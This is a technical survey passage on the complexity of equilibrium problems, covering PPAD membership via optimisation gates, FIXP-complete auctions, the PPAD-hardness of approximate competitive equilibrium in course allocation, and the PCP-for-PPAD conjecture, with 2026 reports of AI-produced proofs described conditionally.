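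Chen and colleagues thus prove that finding an exact pacing equilibrium is in PPAD, and that an equilibrium with rational numbers always exists. The earlier existence proof took a limit and didn't show this. The final linear program is fairly standard, but the step that repairs ties uses the rules of this auction, so other problems need a different repair.

### Optimisation inside the circuit

In *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions*, Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen, Høgh and Hollender give a more general method. Their *linear-OPT-gate* is a component that solves a convex optimisation problem inside a piecewise-linear circuit:

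minimise f(x; c) subject to Ax ≤ b and −R ≤ xᵢ ≤ R for every i.

| Part of the problem | May it depend on other values in the circuit? |
|---|---|
| Right-hand sides b, parameters c of the objective, bound R | yes |
| Constraint matrix A | no |
| Circuit for the gradient of f | no, but its inputs x and c may vary |

At least one x must satisfy the constraints, and f must be convex in x. The gradient of f must be piecewise linear, though f itself need not be. Where f has a kink, any subgradient can be used instead of the gradient. The gate therefore solves all linear programs with a fixed matrix and many quadratic programs. If several points are optimal, it may return any of them.

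The matrix A has to be fixed because PPAD problems have rational solutions. If A could vary, a gate could minimise x subject to ax ≥ 1 and −2 ≤ x ≤ 2, which gives 1/a for any a between 1 and 2. A circuit could then compute the map y ↦ 2/y on the interval from 1 to 2. Its only fixed point is √2, but every piecewise-linear circuit that maps such an interval to itself has a rational fixed point.

The solution of a linear program can jump when its data change, whereas a piecewise-linear circuit is continuous. The gate therefore uses auxiliary variables, which the circuit takes as inputs and returns as outputs. The gate's answer has to be correct only when the circuit returns these variables unchanged, as it does at a fixed point.

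The simplest example is a switch H(x) that is 1 for x > 0, 0 for x < 0 and anything between 0 and 1 for x = 0. An auxiliary variable z represents the value of the switch and is updated to z + x, clipped to [0, 1]. The only fixed point is z = 1 if x > 0 and z = 0 if x < 0. If x = 0, every z in [0, 1] is a fixed point.

In the earlier traffic example, where drivers are indifferent at x = 1/3, the best response is H(1 − 3x). The circuit sends (x, z) to (z, z + 1 − 3x), with the second coordinate clipped to [0, 1]. Its only fixed point is x = z = 1/3, the exact equilibrium, which no decimal grid contains. At other points, z may be far from a best response, but the reduction uses only fixed points of the whole circuit, where the auxiliary variables are also unchanged.

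**Replacing a product by a constant.** The gate keeps its current answer x as a set of auxiliary variables. It uses a switch μᵢ for each constraint, which is 1 if x violates the constraint, 0 if x satisfies it with room to spare, and anything in between if the constraint holds exactly. With v as the gradient of f at x, the new answer is

x − εv − Aᵀμ,

cut off at −R and R. The term εv moves x towards lower values of f, and Aᵀμ pushes it back towards the permitted region. If a permitted x stays unchanged, the two effects cancel, and only constraints that hold exactly push back. For convex f, this implies that x is optimal.

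We also have to rule out fixed points outside the permitted region. Suppose we want to maximise x subject to x ≤ 1/3 and −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. Then v = −1, and the new answer is x + ε − μ. With ε = 0.1, x rises if it is below 1/3, falls if it is above, and stays unchanged at 1/3 with μ = 0.1. With ε = 2, the objective pushes x up more strongly than the constraint pushes it down, so x rises to the bound x = 1 and stays there, although x = 1 is not permitted.

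In an earlier gate for FIXP, the same four researchers prevented this by multiplying the gradient by a factor that depends on x. But a piecewise-linear circuit cannot multiply two variables, so here they need a constant factor ε that works for all inputs. They compute a number γ\* > 0 from A such that, at every forbidden x, the violated constraints push back with strength greater than γ\*. If K is an upper bound on the length of the gradient, ε = γ\*/K is small enough. Both numbers have polynomially many digits and don't depend on the values of b and c, so the reduction can fix ε when it builds the circuit.

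### Two-player Nash equilibrium with the gate

With this gate, Nash's existence proof by Kakutani's theorem becomes a membership proof in a few steps.

1. **Write down the best response.** Suppose the opponent plays strategy k with probability xₖ. A player's best responses are the solutions of a linear program: maximise Σⱼ yⱼpⱼ subject to Σⱼ yⱼ = 1 and yⱼ ≥ 0, where pⱼ = Σₖ u(j, k)xₖ is the expected payoff of strategy j.
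2. **Check the gate's conditions.** The constraints are the same for all x, and probability distributions satisfy them. The gradient consists of the numbers pⱼ, which a circuit can compute by multiplying each xₖ by a constant payoff.
3. **Combine two gates.** One takes player 2's strategy and returns a best response for player 1, and the other does the reverse. Together they map each pair of strategies to a pair of best responses.
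4. **Replace the gates with ordinary circuits.** This adds auxiliary variables between 0 and 1. The result is a piecewise-linear circuit, and finding one of its fixed points is in PPAD because Linear-FIXP = PPAD.
5. **Read off the equilibrium.** At a fixed point the auxiliary variables are unchanged, so both gates work correctly. Each player's strategy is then a best response to the other's, and the pair is an exact Nash equilibrium.

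The proof needs no grid, no tie-breaking rule and no argument about secondary rays. Step 2 fails with three players because pⱼ contains products of two opponents' probabilities. But the proof works for polymatrix games with any number of players, where each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from two-player games.

More generally, it covers concave games whose payoffs have piecewise-linear gradients, for which the earlier oracle method gives only approximate equilibria. A player's permitted choices may also depend on the other players, as long as this changes only the right-hand sides of the constraints. *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* includes many further applications:

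| Problem | Earlier proof for exact solutions | What the gate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic networks with many small drivers or a few large ones | special pivoting methods, for linear delays | piecewise-linear delays |
| Markets whose utilities are sums of piecewise-linear functions, one per good | Lemke's algorithm, or rounding | utilities with exponentially many pieces |
| Pacing with budgets | rounding | a shorter proof |
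| Cutting a cake so that nobody envies another's piece | rounding, for piecewise-constant values | values from any piecewise-linear circuit |
| Dividing rooms and rent among tenants without envy | none | first membership proof |

The usual pivoting proofs cannot handle utilities with exponentially many pieces, because the linear complementarity problem has variables for every piece. The gate can use a short Boolean circuit that computes the pieces on demand. To find the right piece, the piecewise-linear circuit first extracts the binary digits of x with switches. This extraction is unreliable exactly when x is a whole number, so the circuit does the calculation for two shifted copies of x and uses the copy that is not near a whole number.

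Some of these proofs also need conditional constraints, such as "if one good offers better value than another, spend almost nothing on the second". The gate handles them by minimising the total violation of the constraints that apply. This requires multiplying a variable y by a switch H(x), which is possible when y ≥ 0 because H(x)·y is then a solution of the linear program that maximises vx over v subject to 0 ≤ v ≤ y.

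### Sellers who undercut each other

Two papers from November 2026 concern problems on either side of the border between PPAD and FIXP. *Settling the Time and Structural Complexity of Bertrand Networks* studies sellers who each set one price between 0 and 1. Some buyers can buy from only one seller, and others choose the cheaper of two. Restricting prices to the grid described earlier gives a polymatrix game, since a seller's revenue is a sum over the markets shared with other sellers, plus a term that depends only on the seller's own price. The gate therefore shows that finding an exact equilibrium on the grid is in PPAD, and so is finding an approximate equilibrium of the network.

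For an error of 0.01, the grid has 201 prices. The number of prices grows as 1/ε, so this reduction, unlike most of the earlier ones, does not take polynomial time when ε is exponentially small.

Without the grid, exact equilibria can be much more complicated. Suppose sellers 1 and 2 compete for one unit of buyers, and seller 1 has another unit of buyers to itself. In equilibrium, both sellers choose random prices between 1/2 and 1. For any p in this range below 1, seller 1's price is at most p with probability 1 − 1/(2p), and seller 2's price is at most p with probability 2 − 1/p. Seller 1 charges 1 with the remaining probability of 1/2. Seller 1 earns 1 and seller 2 earns 1/2, and neither can gain by changing its price.

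In larger networks, the formulas can change from one price interval to the next. The paper proves that 2ⁿ intervals are enough for n sellers, whatever their equilibrium revenues, and that some revenues require exponentially many. In one network with 84 sellers, the only equilibrium with certain revenues has at least 3,145,726 intervals. It remains open whether such networks have simpler equilibria with different revenues. If some have none, no polynomial-time reduction could write out an exact equilibrium interval by interval.

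### Auctions with irrational equilibria

Shimizu's *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) proves that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete in three auction models close to pacing with budgets. In the first, buyers may not pay more in total than the value of what they win. Multipliers lie between 1 and a fixed cap, and a buyer who pays less than the value of what they win must use the cap. In the second, sellers with budgets bid for ranked advertising positions and may own several products. The third is *throttling*, in which bids are fixed and each buyer enters all the auctions with some probability and otherwise enters none.

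Replacing the budget with a limit based on value brings back a division. If a buyer ties for the highest bid on a good, the price equals the buyer's own bid, αᵢvᵢⱼ, so spending s on the good buys a value of s/αᵢ. A budget limits only the sum of the amounts s, which is linear, but the value-based limit compares these amounts with s/αᵢ, a quotient of two variables.

For the hardness proofs, Shimizu shows that computing exact fixed points is FIXP-complete even for systems that use only linear functions cut off at 0 and 1 and the function 1/(1 + τx), for any fixed rational τ > 0. With τ = 1, for example, the equation x = 1/(1 + x) has the irrational solution (√5 − 1)/2. The price rule alone cannot produce 1/(1 + τx), because the second-highest bid is a piecewise-linear function of the bids, so Shimizu derives it from the conditions that buyers must satisfy in equilibrium.

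Throttling has irrational equilibria even in very small cases. Take three goods and three buyers, each with a budget of 1/2. Buyers 1, 2 and 3 bid 2 for goods 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and buyers 2, 3 and 1 bid 1 for those same goods. A buyer pays only when the lower bidder for the good they bid 2 on also takes part. If the buyers participate with probabilities θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, their expected payments are θ₁θ₂, θ₂θ₃ and θ₃θ₁.

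In equilibrium, a buyer with money left over must take part with probability 1. Suppose θ₁θ₂ is below 1/2. Then θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ is below 1/2, so buyer 2 must spend their whole budget. That would require θ₃ > 1, which is impossible for a probability. The same argument applies to the other buyers. All three products therefore equal 1/2, and the only equilibrium is θ₁ = θ₂ = θ₃ = 1/√2.

No reduction to End-of-Line can output this equilibrium exactly. If each buyer takes part with probability 0.7 instead, expected payments are 0.49 and only 2% of each budget is left over. Shimizu cites a proof by Chen, Kroer and Kumar that finding approximate throttling equilibria is PPAD-complete for a small enough constant error.

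## What membership says about hardness and practice

Because finding an A-CEEI is in PPAD, following the End-of-Line path from its given start always leads to a solution in finitely many steps. But nobody could run this procedure for a real school. In the earlier example with 500 students and 50 courses, the name of a single node takes up about 175 megabytes, so the number of possible nodes has more than 400 million digits, and the proof gives no useful limit on how many of them the path visits.

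Membership in PPAD limits how hard A-CEEI can be. If it were NP-hard, NP would equal co-NP, by the argument about total problems in the first section. But membership doesn't show that A-CEEI is hard, because every total search problem with a polynomial-time algorithm is also in PPAD. A reduction for such a problem can ignore the path and compute the solution directly. Evidence against a fast algorithm requires a reduction in the other direction, from a problem already known to be PPAD-complete to A-CEEI.

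### Generalized circuits

The usual starting point is a *generalized circuit*. Its variables take values between 0 and 1, and each is the output of one gate with at most two inputs. The gates can add (with results capped at 1), subtract (with results no lower than 0), multiply by a constant, compare two values, or compute AND, OR and NOT. Unlike an ordinary circuit, a generalized circuit may contain cycles, so we can't always evaluate the gates in order and must instead find values that satisfy all of them at once. For example, if the output of a NOT gate is also its input, the value must satisfy x = 1 − x, so x = 1/2.

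In the problem ε-GCircuit, each gate may be off by ε. The comparison gate must return roughly 1 if its first input is smaller than its second by more than ε, and roughly 0 if it is larger by more than ε. If the inputs are within ε of each other, any output is allowed. Without this tolerance, some circuits would have no solution. Suppose a gate checks whether x is less than 1/3, and its output is x itself. Then x can't be more than ε below 1/3, because the gate would return roughly 1, or more than ε above it, because the gate would return roughly 0. The only solutions are within ε of 1/3.

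Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng introduced generalized circuits to prove that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-hard. Othman and colleagues apply these circuits to course allocation, using course prices to represent the values of variables. For each gate they design a *gadget*, a small group of courses and students that forces the price of an output course to be approximately the gate's function of the input prices.

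### A NOT gate made of students

Suppose β = 0.01 and the clearing error α is at most 11.2, which is Budish's bound for 50 courses and bundles of up to five. The input course c has price p, and the output course d has 24 seats. Forty-eight students want both c and d and will accept nothing else. At most 12 other students are interested in d.

In every A-CEEI, the price of d must then be between 1 − p and 1 − p + β:

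- **If d costs more than 1 − p + β**, the pair costs more than 1 + β, which exceeds every budget. None of the 48 students can buy it, so at most 12 students take d and at least 12 of its seats are empty. That alone is a clearing error of 12.
- **If d costs less than 1 − p**, the pair costs less than 1, so all 48 students can afford it. They fill the 24 seats twice over, which is a clearing error of at least 24.

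Both errors exceed 11.2. For example, if c costs 0.30, d must cost between 0.70 and 0.71. In general, the gadget needs n > 4α students who want the pair, n/2 seats in d, and at most n/4 other students interested in d.

### Why class sizes need amplifying

When d is the input of another gate, that gate's gadget adds its own students to d, and they count towards the limit of n/4 other students. Each NOT gadget must therefore have at least four times as many students as the next one. If the last gadget in a chain of ten has 48 students, the first needs about 12.6 million. A cycle can't meet this requirement, because a gadget would have to be at least four times as large as itself.

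Othman and colleagues solve this with a gadget that copies a price from a course c to a larger course c′. It uses ten intermediate courses, c₁ to c₁₀. For α = 11.2, the following numbers work:

| Students | Number | Acceptable bundles, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Input group | 1,200 | {c, c₁}, {c, c₂}, …, {c, c₁₀} |
| Group i, for each i from 1 to 10 | 588 | {c′, cᵢ}, {cᵢ}, {cᵢ₊₁}, …, {c₁₀} |
| Students from later gadgets | up to 2,400 | any bundles that include c′ |

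Each intermediate course has 600 seats and c′ has 4,800. If c costs p, each intermediate course must cost between 1 − p and 1 − p + β, as in the NOT gadget.

1. **Too expensive.** Let cᵢ be the first intermediate course above this range. The input group can't afford it together with c. Students in earlier groups prefer their own, cheaper course. That leaves the 588 students of group i for 600 seats, so at least 12 seats are empty.
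2. **Too cheap.** If cᵢ is below the range, everyone in the input group can afford {c, cᵢ} and takes it or something better. The students in groups 1 to i also take one of the first i courses. These courses have 600i seats for 1,200 + 588i students, so they are at least 1,080 students over capacity in total. At least one of them is over by 108 or more.

If c′ costs more than p + β, then {c′, cᵢ} costs more than 1 + β for every i, and only the students from later gadgets can take c′. They fill at most half of its 4,800 seats. If c′ costs less than p − β, all 5,880 students in the ten groups can afford their favourite bundle, and c′ is at least 1,080 students over capacity. So the price of c′ is within β of the price of c.

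The copy adds 1,200 students to c, but up to 2,400 others may want c′. Each copy therefore doubles the number of students that later gadgets can add. The hardest gates to build reduce this number by a factor of 2⁸, so eight copies in a row restore it, and a ninth allows two later gates to use the same output. Every gate can then have the same number of students, which makes cycles possible. The class sizes grow only in proportion to α, and α grows with the square root of the number of courses, so the reduction takes polynomial time.

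Together with the membership proof, this makes A-CEEI PPAD-complete. The hardness doesn't depend on Budish's bound, because with larger classes the gadgets still work when α is a small constant fraction of the average number of students per course.

### How unequal the budgets may be

The prices in these gadgets are accurate only to within a multiple of β. Chen, Deng and Teng had proved that ε-GCircuit is PPAD-complete when ε shrinks polynomially with the size of the circuit, so Othman and colleagues could prove hardness only for a β that shrinks too. That left open whether the problem is easy for a fixed β such as one percent.

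Rubinstein (2016), in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium*, proved that ε-GCircuit is PPAD-complete for some constant ε, and A-CEEI is therefore PPAD-complete for some constant β. The obstacle was simulating a Brouwer map that has a different formula on each of many small cubes, because comparison gates can't reliably determine which formula applies near a boundary between cubes. Chen, Deng and Teng had evaluated the map at polynomially many shifted copies of the point and averaged the results, since each copy might be too close to a different boundary. The copies had to be very close together to stay near the original point, which forced ε to be small.

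Rubinstein starts from a map by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis that moves points in almost the same way on all sides of a corner where several boundaries meet, so the circuit doesn't need to identify the cube there. Elsewhere, at most one boundary is nearby, and a constant number of shifted copies, spaced a constant distance apart, is enough.

In *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) showed that with the standard gates, the problem is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for every constant ε of at least 1/6. Previously, it was known to be easy only for ε of at least 1/2, where setting every variable to 1/2 satisfies every gate. The 1/6 threshold doesn't determine the largest β for which A-CEEI is hard, because the course gadgets lose constant factors. A-CEEI does become easy if budgets may differ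 enormously, since the serial dictatorship described earlier then clears the market exactly.

### Asking for a smaller clearing error

Othman and colleagues prove that improving on Budish's bound for a school's own data is NP-hard in general, even by a constant factor. More precisely, for any β between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish between markets that have an exact equilibrium from equal incomes and markets in which every A-CEEI has a clearing error of at least a constant times √(N + M). In the markets they construct, this lower bound is also a constant times √(kM).

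The reduction starts from logical formulas in which every clause has three variables and every variable appears in five clauses. It is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas of this type from those in which at least a fixed fraction of the clauses must fail. The reduction builds a gadget for each variable and each clause. If the formula is satisfiable, the market clears exactly. Otherwise, every failed clause causes an error in its own gadget or in that of one of its variables.

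For example, suppose at least 5,000 of 100,000 clauses must fail. An error in a variable's gadget can account for at most five of them, so at least 1,000 gadgets have an error. If each is off by at least one seat, the clearing error is at least √1,000, or about 32. Because the number of failed clauses grows in proportion to the number of courses, the error grows with the square root of the number of courses, as Budish's bound does.

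This is compatible with membership in PPAD because the two results concern different problems. Budish's theorem guarantees a solution at his bound. If we ask for a much smaller error, some markets have no solution, so the problem is no longer total and the argument against NP-hardness doesn't apply. Knowing that a market has an exact equilibrium doesn't help. If an algorithm quickly found a better solution in every such market, we could run it on the market built from any formula and check the result. A small clearing error would mean that the formula is satisfiable.

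### When some gates may fail

A small clearing error allows some gadgets to fail, but the NP-hardness proof still works because satisfying even most of the clauses is hard, by the *PCP theorem* (short for probabilistically checkable proofs). No such theorem was available for the PPAD-hardness proof, which instead makes the classes so large that a single failed gadget exceeds the permitted clearing error.

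With small classes, some gadgets could fail. A NOT gadget with n students fails only if its output course is off by at least n/4 seats. At Budish's bound, α² = kM/2, so at most

α²/(n/4)² = 8kM/n²

output courses can be off by that much. For k = 3 and n = 100, this is 0.24% of the number of courses. To prove hardness for classes of a fixed size, one needs a circuit problem that remains hard when a small fraction of the gates fail.

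The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture (Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2016) is that, for some constants ε, δ > 0, it is PPAD-hard to find values for a given generalized circuit that satisfy at least a fraction 1 − δ of its gates up to an error of ε.

Rubinstein reports that the conjecture implies a version of the A-CEEI result that allows for such failures. The constant δ can't be large, because Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos solve the problem in polynomial time for every δ above 1/5. They do the same for a related problem, Pure-Circuit, for every δ above 1/8 if each variable is the input of exactly one gate. In that case at most half of the gates have two inputs. Ignoring about a quarter of those, an eighth of all gates, splits the rest into groups of bounded size, and an algorithm can then solve each group by trying all possibilities.

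Several results from 2026 rely on the conjecture:

| Problem | Hardness without the conjecture | Hardness with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hylland–Zeckhauser markets with N buyers and three utility values | error of order 1/N | constant error |
| Fisher markets with nearly optimal bundles | none | constant error in bundles and clearing |
| Correlated equilibria of certain games with input size N | exponentially small error | error N⁻ᶜ for some constant c |

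*Hylland–Zeckhauser markets* closely resemble course allocation. Each of N buyers has one unit of artificial money and must receive one of N goods, such as dormitory rooms. Each buyer purchases probabilities of getting the various goods, which add up to 1, and a lottery then assigns the goods. If every buyer has only two utility values, a fast algorithm finds an exact equilibrium. Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*, prove that a third value makes the problem PPAD-complete, even if all buyers use the same three values 0, a and 1.

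The unconditional result requires an error of order 1/N. With a constant error, each buyer may misspend a little money, and the total misspent grows with the market. Each gadget works as long as little of this money reaches it or its neighbours, so only a small fraction of the gadgets fail. The proof relies on the conjecture to handle these failures.

For Fisher markets, where buyers have money instead of goods, the implication also holds in reverse. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos report that *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* shows that the conjecture is true if a broad class of these markets is PPAD-hard with constant errors.

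In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws a strategy for every player and tells each player only their own, and nobody can gain by deviating from it. Linear programming finds such equilibria quickly when each player has a short list of strategies. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* considers games in which players choose points from polytopes. It proves that finding a correlated equilibrium in which the mediator draws from polynomially many strategy profiles is PPAD-hard. The result for the less demanding accuracy in the table relies on the conjecture.

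On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture in the manuscript *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: a quasilinear reduction*. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, lists the manuscript as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". A *quasilinear* reduction increases the size of an instance only by logarithmic factors. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein had asked for this stronger form, but the market results need only a polynomial-time reduction.

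If the proof is correct, all the results in the last column of the table become unconditional. The theorem would also settle the Fisher market case described earlier as open, in which bundles may fall short of optimal by a constant. The October paper by Panageas and colleagues and the one on correlated equilibria still state their results as conditional, the latter until human experts have checked the proof.

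### Running times and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

PPAD-hardness concerns only whether a problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Lower bounds on specific running times need stronger assumptions. The best-known example of this distinction is finding an ε-Nash equilibrium, for constant ε, in a two-player game where each player has n strategies. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that in some such equilibrium each player uses only about (log n)/ε² strategies, with probabilities that are multiples of a fixed fraction. Trying all such combinations takes n^(O(log n)) time, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

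*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proves that this is essentially optimal under the *Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD*. The hypothesis is that End-of-Line takes time about 2ˢ for circuits of total size s, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. It is modelled on the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that for some c > 0, no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas with n variables and three variables per clause in time 2^(cn).

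In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had disproved the ordinary hypothesis (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). The manuscript comes with a formalisation in the proof checker Lean (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*).

If the refutation holds, it also affects the hypothesis for PPAD, because we can write the search for an End-of-Line solution as a satisfiability problem. The variables are the bits of a node v and the outputs of the gates used to compute S(v), P(S(v)), P(v) and S(P(v)). The clauses require the gates to work correctly and v to be a solution. The number of variables is proportional to s, so if satisfiability takes less than 2^(cn) for every c > 0, End-of-Line takes less than 2^(cs) for every c > 0.

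A strict version of the hypothesis for PPAD, with 2^(cs) as the lower bound, would then be false too. Rubinstein's version allows for logarithmic factors, so a running time of 2^(s/log s) would not contradict it. Whether the new satisfiability algorithm would refute this version depends on how much time it saves. A running time of 2^(n^0.99), for example, would be enough.

Even then, two-player games might not have a faster algorithm. Rubinstein's reduction turns End-of-Line instances into games, so a faster algorithm for End-of-Line would only remove the reason for thinking that the games are hard. PPAD-completeness results would still hold, since they use only polynomial-time reductions, and a subexponential algorithm can still be far from polynomial. The result of Fleming and colleagues in the random oracle model would also hold, because a faster satisfiability algorithm doesn't reduce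 the number of queries a solver must make to a random function.

### Course allocation in practice

These hardness results don't rule out good performance on the preferences students actually submit. The Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania has assigned its MBA students to courses with a heuristic that Othman and two co-authors published in 2010. The heuristic searches over prices, raising those of over-filled courses and lowering those of under-filled ones. Othman and colleagues report that it often finds prices with a clearing error much smaller than Budish's bound, but that on some inputs the error exceeds the bound.

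A plain version of this search can get stuck in the two-course market from the section on finding prices. Student A can spend 1.03 on both courses together. Student B prefers course 1, can spend 1.01 on it, and otherwise takes course 2. Suppose each step raises a course's price by 0.01 per extra student and lowers it by 0.01 per empty seat. At prices of 1.01 and 0.02, both students take course 1, so its price rises to 1.02. A can then no longer afford both courses and takes neither, while B takes course 2. Course 1 is now empty, so its price falls back to 1.01, and the search alternates between these two pairs of prices forever.

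Both points are acceptable here, since their clearing error of 1 is below Budish's bound of √2. In a larger market, a search may cycle among points that all exceed the bound. The school then knows from Budish's theorem that the search has missed a better outcome. Below the bound, the theorem doesn't guarantee a better outcome, so the school can't tell whether it is worth searching further.

*Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, the 2023 paper by Budish, Gao, Othman, Rubinstein and Zhang, adds a second kind of adjustment, to students' budgets. At each set of prices, the algorithm solves an integer program to find the small budget changes that most reduce the clearing error. This resembles the last steps of the existence proof, which keep prices fixed and choose budgets to support the assignment.

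Changing students' budgets can clear a market when changing prices alone can't. In the earlier example with four one-seat courses, four students with budgets of 1 want the bundles {1,2}, {3,4}, {1,3} and {2,4}. No prices near 1/2 let only the first two students afford their bundles. But if every course costs 0.501 and those two students have budgets of 1.002, only they can afford their bundles, and the market clears exactly.

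Budish and his co-authors report that the new algorithm is several orders of magnitude faster than the previous one. A version of it is in use, and it achieves zero clearing error on real course allocation problems. The NP-hardness result implies that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can do this in every market that has an exact equilibrium. However, real preferences may not resemble those in the markets used in the hardness proof.

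The extra speed also made it possible to test incentives by running the mechanism many times with altered preferences. These experiments found that students with real preferences could benefit from simple misreports, although theory predicts little gain from misreporting in very large markets. Budish and his co-authors therefore strengthened the mechanism's condition on envy, which greatly reduced the opportunities to gain by misreporting.
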